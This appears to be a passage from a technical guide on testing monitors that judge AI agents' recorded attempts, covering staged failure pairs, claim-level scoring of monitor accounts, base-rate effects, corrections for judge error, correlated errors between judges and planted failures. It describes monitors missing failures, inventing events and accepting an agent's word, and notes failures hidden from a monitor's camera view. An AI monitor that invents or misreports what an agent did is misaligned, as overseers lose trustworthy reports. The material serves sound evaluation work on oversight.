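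The invented team's script and reviewers gave different results for 14 recordings. In nine of them, the script had checked the wrong folder. In the other five, the reviewers had missed that the agent attached an old version of the file. Relying on either source alone would have left errors in the gold labels.

### Check that the answers depend on the footage

The 90 staged recordings form 45 pairs. Both recordings in a pair have the same instruction but differ in one decisive detail, such as whether the agent presses Send or Cancel, picks Dana or the staff list, or attaches the new file or the old one. Another option is to swap the instructions between two similar recordings. As in *TimeBlind*, the monitor gets credit for a pair only if it judges both recordings correctly.

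People should check the pairs of clips first. Li and colleagues had raters compare 45 pairs for each kind of change, mixed with pairs of identical clips. The raters recognised all 64 identical pairs as ties, so they weren't imagining differences. For the hardest change to see, a slight loss of picture quality, they agreed with the intended answer only 84% of the time. If people can't see the decisive detail in the team's recordings, the monitor's errors on those recordings are weak evidence of how reliable it is.

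The team then runs the test again with altered footage:

| Change | What a sound monitor does | What it means if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the video but keep the text | Answers "can't tell" unless the text settles the question | It guesses or believes the agent |
| Shuffle the frames and hide all clocks and timestamps | Does no better than chance on the order of events | It assumes the usual order |
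| Remove every frame that shows the key event | Answers "can't tell" about that event | It fills in what it expects |

Shuffling makes sense only for recordings in which the order matters and something visibly changes, so Li and colleagues shuffled only the clips with the most motion.

If testing shows that the monitor is poor at judging the order of events, giving it more frames may not help. When Li and colleagues went from four frames to the most each model could take, accuracy on shuffled clips rose by an average of 1.5 points, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell. Training models on pairs like those in the test raised accuracy on new clips to between 85% and 90%, but only for the kinds of change they had trained on.

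### Score accounts claim by claim

The team tests accounts separately from verdicts. For 60 of the test recordings, reviewers list everything important that the agent did. They do this before reading the monitor's account, because otherwise they would tend to check only the events it includes.

*video-SALMONN 2* (2025) uses a simple scheme that sorts errors into events that are missing, described incorrectly or invented. Suppose the agent did eight things in one recording, and the monitor makes seven claims. Five are correct. One gives Dana as the recipient instead of the staff list, and one describes a search in the company directory that never took place. The account leaves out two events, a dismissed warning and a deleted folder. The team calculates

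precision = correct claims / all claims = 5/7 = 71%

recall = events correctly reported / all events = 5/8 = 63%

Both numbers are necessary, because a monitor can raise one while lowering the other. If it reported only the three most obvious events, its precision would be 100% and its recall 38%. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one captioning model had the best precision among open models on one benchmark, but a recall 4.5 points below a rival's. Checking only whether a report covers the expected events is also a mistake. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), it makes wordy models look less prone to invention because they mention more. *OmniCapBench* (2026) compares captions with the reference in both directions to prevent this.

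*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026) found that, among six captioning models, those that left more out did not tend to invent less. The correlation between omissions and factual errors was −0.02 with one method of finding errors and +0.71 with another. Six models is a small sample, but the gap between the methods is a good reason to count both kinds of error directly when testing a monitor, rather than infer one from the other.

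Averages can still hide the errors that matter. An account that gets seven trivial events right and the recipient wrong has a recall of 88%, but it is useless to the customer. The team therefore reports separate scores for the claims it listed at the start. *NOAH* (2025) counts both the share of captions with at least one error and the share of events with errors, because the first doesn't show how many errors there were and the second doesn't show how they were spread over the captions.

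Matching claims to events by hand is slow, and another model can do it faster. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, Gemini 3.1 Pro found an average of 1.19 defects in Gemini's captions and between 1.64 and 2.48 in those by other models. Kimi K3 likewise found the fewest in Kimi's. Part of each difference may be real, but the pattern suggests that models score captions from their own family too leniently. The team uses a scoring model from a different family than the monitor's and checks a sample of its decisions by hand.

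### What the team finds

These are the invented monitor's verdicts on the 260 test recordings:

| Recordings | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and spreadsheet, natural | 88 of 96 (92%) | 20 of 24 (83%) | – |
| Mail and spreadsheet, staged | 17 of 20 (85%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 |
| Calendar, natural | 56 of 64 (88%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | – |
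| Calendar, staged | 9 of 10 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 3 of 10 |

The monitor meets both targets on natural attempts in the two familiar programs. It misses many of the staged failures, which differ from success in a single detail, and it does badly on the calendar. Some of these groups are small, so the true rates could be quite different.

The other tests are more informative. When the team removes the frames that show the recipient, the monitor still names a recipient in 13 of 40 recordings. In the accounts, it mentions only four of 11 unrequested changes.

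The team decides to use the monitor's verdicts for mail and spreadsheet tasks, take email recipients from the mail server's log, and have people review the calendar tasks. It drops the claim that the agent did nothing else, because the monitor missed most of the evidence against that claim.

If the developers now study the calendar errors and improve the prompt, they can no longer use those 100 recordings as an unseen test. They will need new ones, preferably from a fourth program.

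### Retest after changes and plant known failures

The results apply to one combination of model, prompt, frame rate and surrounding software, so the team repeats the test after every change and records the exact model version. The version is easy to overlook. Dong and colleagues recorded that one of their two AI annotators was a Claude Sonnet model, but they did not record which version.

A new version of a monitor should be compared with the old one verdict by verdict, because corrected verdicts and new errors can cancel out in the total score. The team first reruns the old monitor unchanged, and 16 of its 260 verdicts change by chance. With a new version of the model, 35 verdicts change: 12 become right and 23 become wrong. Most of the new errors are failures that the monitor accepts as successes, so the team keeps the old version.

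A monitor's accuracy can drop when the agent improves or a program's design changes, even if the monitor stays the same. Staff notice false alarms because they have to deal with them, but a missed failure looks just like a success. So each week, the team uses a test account to run ten tasks with deliberate mistakes and ten without, and mixes the recordings in with the real ones. If the monitor usually catches eight of the ten mistakes and then catches only four, somebody investigates.

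Planted recordings must look like real ones, or the monitor may respond to the test account's name instead of the mistake. The team also removes planted recordings from the agent's statistics and training data, and makes sure that any alarm they trigger can't block a real customer's account.

Planting failures only tests the monitor on mistakes that somebody thought of. So each month the team also draws a random sample of attempts that the monitor accepted and has people judge them without seeing the monitor's account. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a similar blind check of an automatic verifier, in which people agreed with 87 of 100 verdicts. When the reviewers find a kind of mistake that the team had not considered, the team adds it to the next month's planted failures.

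## What do test scores say about errors in real use?

The number of missed failures and false alarms people will get depends on both the monitor's two recalls and how often the agent fails. The agent's failure rate is usually different in real use than in the test.

### When failures are rare

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall accuracy in *OSReward*, correctly identifying 88.9% of failures and 91.1% of successes. More than half of the attempts that Sun and colleagues collected were failures. If the same monitor watched an agent that failed in only 20 of 1,000 attempts, then at these rates it would catch about 18 of the failures and wrongly reject about 87 of the 980 successes, so only about 17% of its alarms would be real.

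If π is the share of attempts that fail, F the fail recall and S the success recall, then

share of alarms that are real = πF / (πF + (1 − π)(1 − S))

| Failures per 1,000 attempts | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 88.6 | 5% |
| 20 | 17.8 | 2.2 | 87.2 | 17% |
| 100 | 88.9 | 11.1 | 80.1 | 53% |
| 300 | 266.7 | 33.3 | 62.3 | 81% |

If the monitor caught every failure by the agent that fails 2% of the time, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 17% to 19%. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would need a success recall of about 98%.

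*OSCAR* (2026), a paper on generating robot videos, gives a second example, in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 judged 100 real clips, half of them failures. It flagged 45 of the 50 failures but also 17 of the 50 successes, so 73% of its alarms were correct. At the same error rates, with 20 failures per 1,000 attempts, it would raise about 351 alarms, and 5% of them would be correct.

### One monitor, three accuracy scores

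Plain accuracy depends on the mix of failures and successes too:

accuracy = πF + (1 − π)S

This explains the gap between RoboFAC-7B's published accuracy of 80.6% and its balanced accuracy of 53% on recordings from the same source. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested it, it caught all 30 failures but accepted only two of 30 successes, so F = 100% and S = 2/30 = 6.7%. With those recalls, the 960 failures and 244 successes in the published test give

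(960 × 1 + 244 × 2/30) / 1,204 = 81%

This almost exactly reproduces the published score. If only 2% of attempts failed, the same detector would be right less than 9% of the time.

The published test for another detector, ViFailback, has 445 failures and 55 successes, so answering "failure" every time scores 89%. The general model Qwen3-VL-8B reportedly scored 90%, only one point higher.

A monitor that accepts every attempt is usually right when failures are rare. With 20 failures per 1,000 attempts, it would be right 98% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 would be right 91% of the time.

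Robot failure rates vary widely. Before Navasardyan and colleagues drew roughly balanced samples, failures made up 7% of RH20T (a large collection of recordings of people steering robots), 11% of the assembly recordings and 94% of a set showing robots moving items between bins. A developer has to find out the rate for the agent in question.

### Estimating the failure rate from the alarms

The share of attempts that the monitor flags is a poor estimate of that rate. In the first example, it flags 10.5% of the attempts, but only 2% fail. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. The flagged share a contains the failures that the monitor catches and the successes it wrongly rejects:

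a = πF + (1 − π)(1 − S) = (1 − S) + π(F + S − 1)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (a + S − 1) / (F + S − 1)

With the numbers from the example, π = (0.105 + 0.911 − 1) / (0.889 + 0.911 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.8 = 0.02, which is the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied this correction to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They simulated a judge that recognised 70% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. Confidence intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected ones contained it about 95% of the time.

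#### How many labels the correction needs

A developer knows F and S only from a limited number of labelled recordings. If the test contained m_F failures and m_S successes, and the monitor then judged n new attempts, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[a(1 − a)/n + π²F(1 − F)/m_F + (1 − π)²S(1 − S)/m_S] / (F + S − 1)²

*OSReward* has 579 failures and 440 successes. With a test set of that size, the 95% interval for the failure rate in 1,000 new attempts is about four percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 6%. With unlimited new attempts, the interval would still be 3.3 points either way because, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, more verdicts from the judge can't remove the uncertainty about its recalls. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 4,700 labelled successes. A developer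 could get the same precision without the monitor by having people label about 750 randomly chosen attempts.

Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction is more precise than labeling the same number of random attempts. By their formula, if both of a monitor's recalls are 90%, the correction is more precise only when the failure rate is between 17% and 83%. If both recalls are below about 85%, labeling random attempts is more precise at every failure rate.

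In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of the agent's attempts. The developer measures how far the monitor's flagged share is above or below the true failure rate in that sample, then corrects the flagged share for all attempts by that amount. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. A tuned version, which gives less weight to a poor monitor, is more precise still.

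Even so, a monitor helps little when failures are rare. If ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the true outcomes, the tuned method makes each label as informative as up to 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the monitor. With the recalls above, 100 labels are as informative as about 115 if 2% of attempts fail, and about 256 if 30% fail.

Prediction-powered inference also requires the labelled sample to have the same failure rate as the agent's real work. If a developer used *OSReward*, where 57% of attempts fail, to correct a flagged share of 10.5%, the method would estimate a failure rate of 13% instead of 2%. Lee and colleagues stress that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the failure rates differ, as long as the two recalls stay the same.

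### How the correction breaks down

The correction divides by F + S − 1, which is zero for a monitor that does no better than chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the assumption that the judge flags real failures more often than successes. If the monitor is only slightly better than chance, a small error in the flagged share produces a large error in the estimate. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share puts the estimate off by 1.25 points for Claude Opus 4.8 on all of *OSReward*, by 5 points for a monitor with a balanced accuracy of 60%, and by 15 points for RoboFAC-7B.

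Corrected estimates can even be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language-model study, had only three labelled examples of one kind for a film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled cases in each of two conditions, and the corrected difference between the conditions could still be anywhere from −15 to +20 points.

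More seriously, the recalls can change between the test and real use. The next table shows what happens if 2% of attempts fail and the developer still uses the recalls from the full *OSReward* test. The last row uses Claude Opus 4.8's recalls on the hard set, which are both about 70%.

| Change in real use | Share flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| Success recall falls by 3 points | 13.4% | 5.7% |
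| Success recall rises by 3 points | 7.6% | −1.7% |
| Fail recall falls to 69.7% | 10.1% | 1.5% |
| Both recalls fall to hard-set levels | 31.0% | 27.6% |

When failures are rare, the estimate depends much more on success recall than on fail recall. A lower fail recall is harder to notice because it barely changes the flagged share, even though missed failures nearly triple, from 2.2 to 6.1 per 1,000 attempts.

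#### When the agent changes

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a fixed monitor catches failures as the agent improves. A simulated robot arm tried to place a cube in a tray, and the monitor, Qwen3.8-27B, judged the final image from a low camera in front of the tray. In one common failure, the robot kept holding the cube above the tray floor. The researchers trained the robot on attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes, so training did not reward fooling the monitor.

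| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended with the cube held above the floor | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of those failures that the monitor accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Such failures accepted, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The monitor missed fewer failures in total but a larger share of those that remained. In more of the remaining failures, the cube was below the tray's rim, which hid the gap beneath the cube. In a separate test, the monitor accepted 148 of 160 failures below the rim and none of 160 above it. Its fail recall is therefore an average that changes with the mix of easy and hard failures. The result comes from one simulated task with one monitor and a simple scripted controller, and Guan and colleagues don't know whether a neural policy would behave the same way.

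Comparisons between two versions of an agent are especially sensitive to judge errors. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which the true success rate rises from 63% to 65%. If the judge's success recall is three percentage points lower for the new version, the measured rate falls by 0.25 percentage points.

Correcting both versions with the same recalls can make this worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared recalls put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. With separate recalls for each model, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

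*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* tested the same shortcut on successive versions of coding agents. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's recalls on the old version raised the error in comparing the two from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase may be noise, because the correction also amplifies noise. Both papers used text judges, but the arithmetic is the same for video. A developer who updates an agent therefore needs new labels for the new version's attempts.

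### How many failures a test needs

Suppose a monitor catches every failure in a test with n failures. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a monitor catches all 20 failures in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 15%. Supporting a claim that it misses under 1% of failures takes about 300 failures with no misses, or about 475 with one miss. If 2% of the agent's attempts fail, the developer would have to label around 15,000 attempts to find 300 natural failures. Staged failures are quicker to collect, but 300 recordings of nearly the same mistake provide much less evidence than recordings of 300 different mistakes.

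The invented team's monitor caught 20 of 24 natural failures (83%) in mail and spreadsheet tasks, above the team's target of 80%. The 95% interval for its fail recall runs from about 64% to 93%, so the test doesn't show that the monitor meets the target.

A test with mostly failures is better for finding out what the monitor misses, but estimating the agent's failure rate requires a different sample. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing up the labels. In the 2% example, it implies about eight labelled successes for every labelled failure, because most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms.

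### Errors add up in accounts

An account can contain many claims, and a user may rely on all of them. If a monitor makes 20 claims about a recording and each is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all 20 are true is

0.95²⁰ = 36%

Each claim would have to be right 99.7% of the time for the whole account to have a 95% chance of being true. By the rule above, showing that accuracy would take about 1,200 claims without an error.

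The proportion of accounts that are entirely true depends on how the false claims are distributed, as well as on how many there are. Suppose each account makes 20 claims and 95% of all claims are true, so that accounts contain one false claim on average. If every account contains exactly one, no account is entirely true. If the monitor gets everything wrong in one recording out of 20 and everything right in the others, 95% of accounts are entirely true. The developer should therefore count how many whole accounts are free of errors as well as how many claims are true.

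Shorter accounts are less likely to contain a false claim, but they leave more out. If the customer needs to know only the recipient, the attachment and whether the agent sent the message, the account can make just three such claims, and all three are true 86% of the time.

### What a second monitor adds

If two monitors each missed 11.1% of failures and their misses were independent, they would both miss only 1.2% of them. In practice, models tend to make the same mistakes, which is why majority voting helped little in *OSReward*.

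Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for judges that choose the better of two text responses. They summarise n judges by the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is now the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise puts nine judges at between 2.0 and 2.4 effective votes.

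The next table applies the correlation of 0.56 to two monitors with Claude Opus 4.8's recalls. It assumes that the correlation is the same for failures and successes, and that 20 of 1,000 attempts fail.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 2.2 | 87 |
| Alarm if either flags, independent errors | 0.2 | 167 |
| Alarm if either flags, correlated errors | 1.4 | 122 |
| Alarm only if both flag, independent errors | 4.2 | 8 |
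| Alarm only if both flag, correlated errors | 3.1 | 52 |

With correlated errors, the second monitor catches about 39% of the failures the first one misses, compared with 89% if the errors were independent. Requiring both to flag an attempt still removes some false alarms, but far fewer than with independent errors.

Switching to another company's model may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when both are accurate. But the newer models that Hossain and colleagues tested shared about as many errors across companies as within one. Robot monitors also share errors. In *FailBench*, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B both misjudged 27% of the recordings that at least one of them misjudged. If each is wrong about a quarter of the time, independent errors would produce an overlap of about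 14%.

Giving a monitor different evidence can help more than changing its model. In one of Guan and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B selected the attempts a robot would learn from. The trained robot succeeded 75.6% of the time when the model had judged each attempt from one camera, and 94.0% when the model also had to accept each attempt from a second camera.

### Thresholds and human review

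A monitor that gives a probability of failure needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but creates more alarms to check. Different models in *OSReward* show the range of this trade-off, although a single model with an adjustable threshold might do better or worse.

Suppose a person takes five minutes to check each alarm and always reaches the right answer. The table shows the hours spent checking plus the hours lost to missed failures, for 1,000 attempts with 20 failures.

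| Monitor | Misses | Alarms | Cost if a miss costs 1 hour | 4 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.6 | 283 | 25 | 30 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.2 | 105 | 11 | 18 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9 | 41 | 7 | 19 | 161 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.0 | 14 | 9 | 33 | 322 |
| No monitor or checks | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 800 |
| People check everything | 0 | – | 83 | 83 | 83 |

The best monitor depends on how much working time a miss wastes. If a miss wastes an hour, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the best choice, and GPT-5.2 is worse than having no monitor. If a miss wastes a full working week, the best option is for people to check everything.

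If the monitor's probabilities are calibrated, the developer can set the threshold directly. Checking an attempt is worthwhile if

probability of failure × cost of a miss > cost of checking

With five minutes per check and four hours per miss, people should check every attempt with more than a 2% chance of failure.

A stricter threshold can also do harm when the monitor selects training data. When Guan and colleagues raised Qwen3-VL-8B's threshold to 0.995 in a stacking task, the model kept only about a third of the successes in their diagnostic set. The trained robot's success rate fell from 91.4% to 72.8%.

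Another option is to refer attempts to people when several judgments disagree, as they did on about a third of the attempts in *CUARewardBench*. About half of the attempts in that benchmark were failures. If an agent instead failed 20 of 1,000 attempts, judges with the same error rates would leave about 387 undecided and reject about 55. People would have to review those 442 recordings, and the judges would still wrongly accept one or two failures.

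Reviewing alarms doesn't reveal what the monitor missed. In the example with Claude Opus 4.8, about two failures remain among 895 accepted attempts. A random sample of 100 accepted attempts has only a 22% chance of including a failure. If the sample contains none, up to 3% of the accepted attempts, or 27, could still be failures. Planting failures measures the miss rate with far less work, because every planted recording tests whether the monitor catches a failure.
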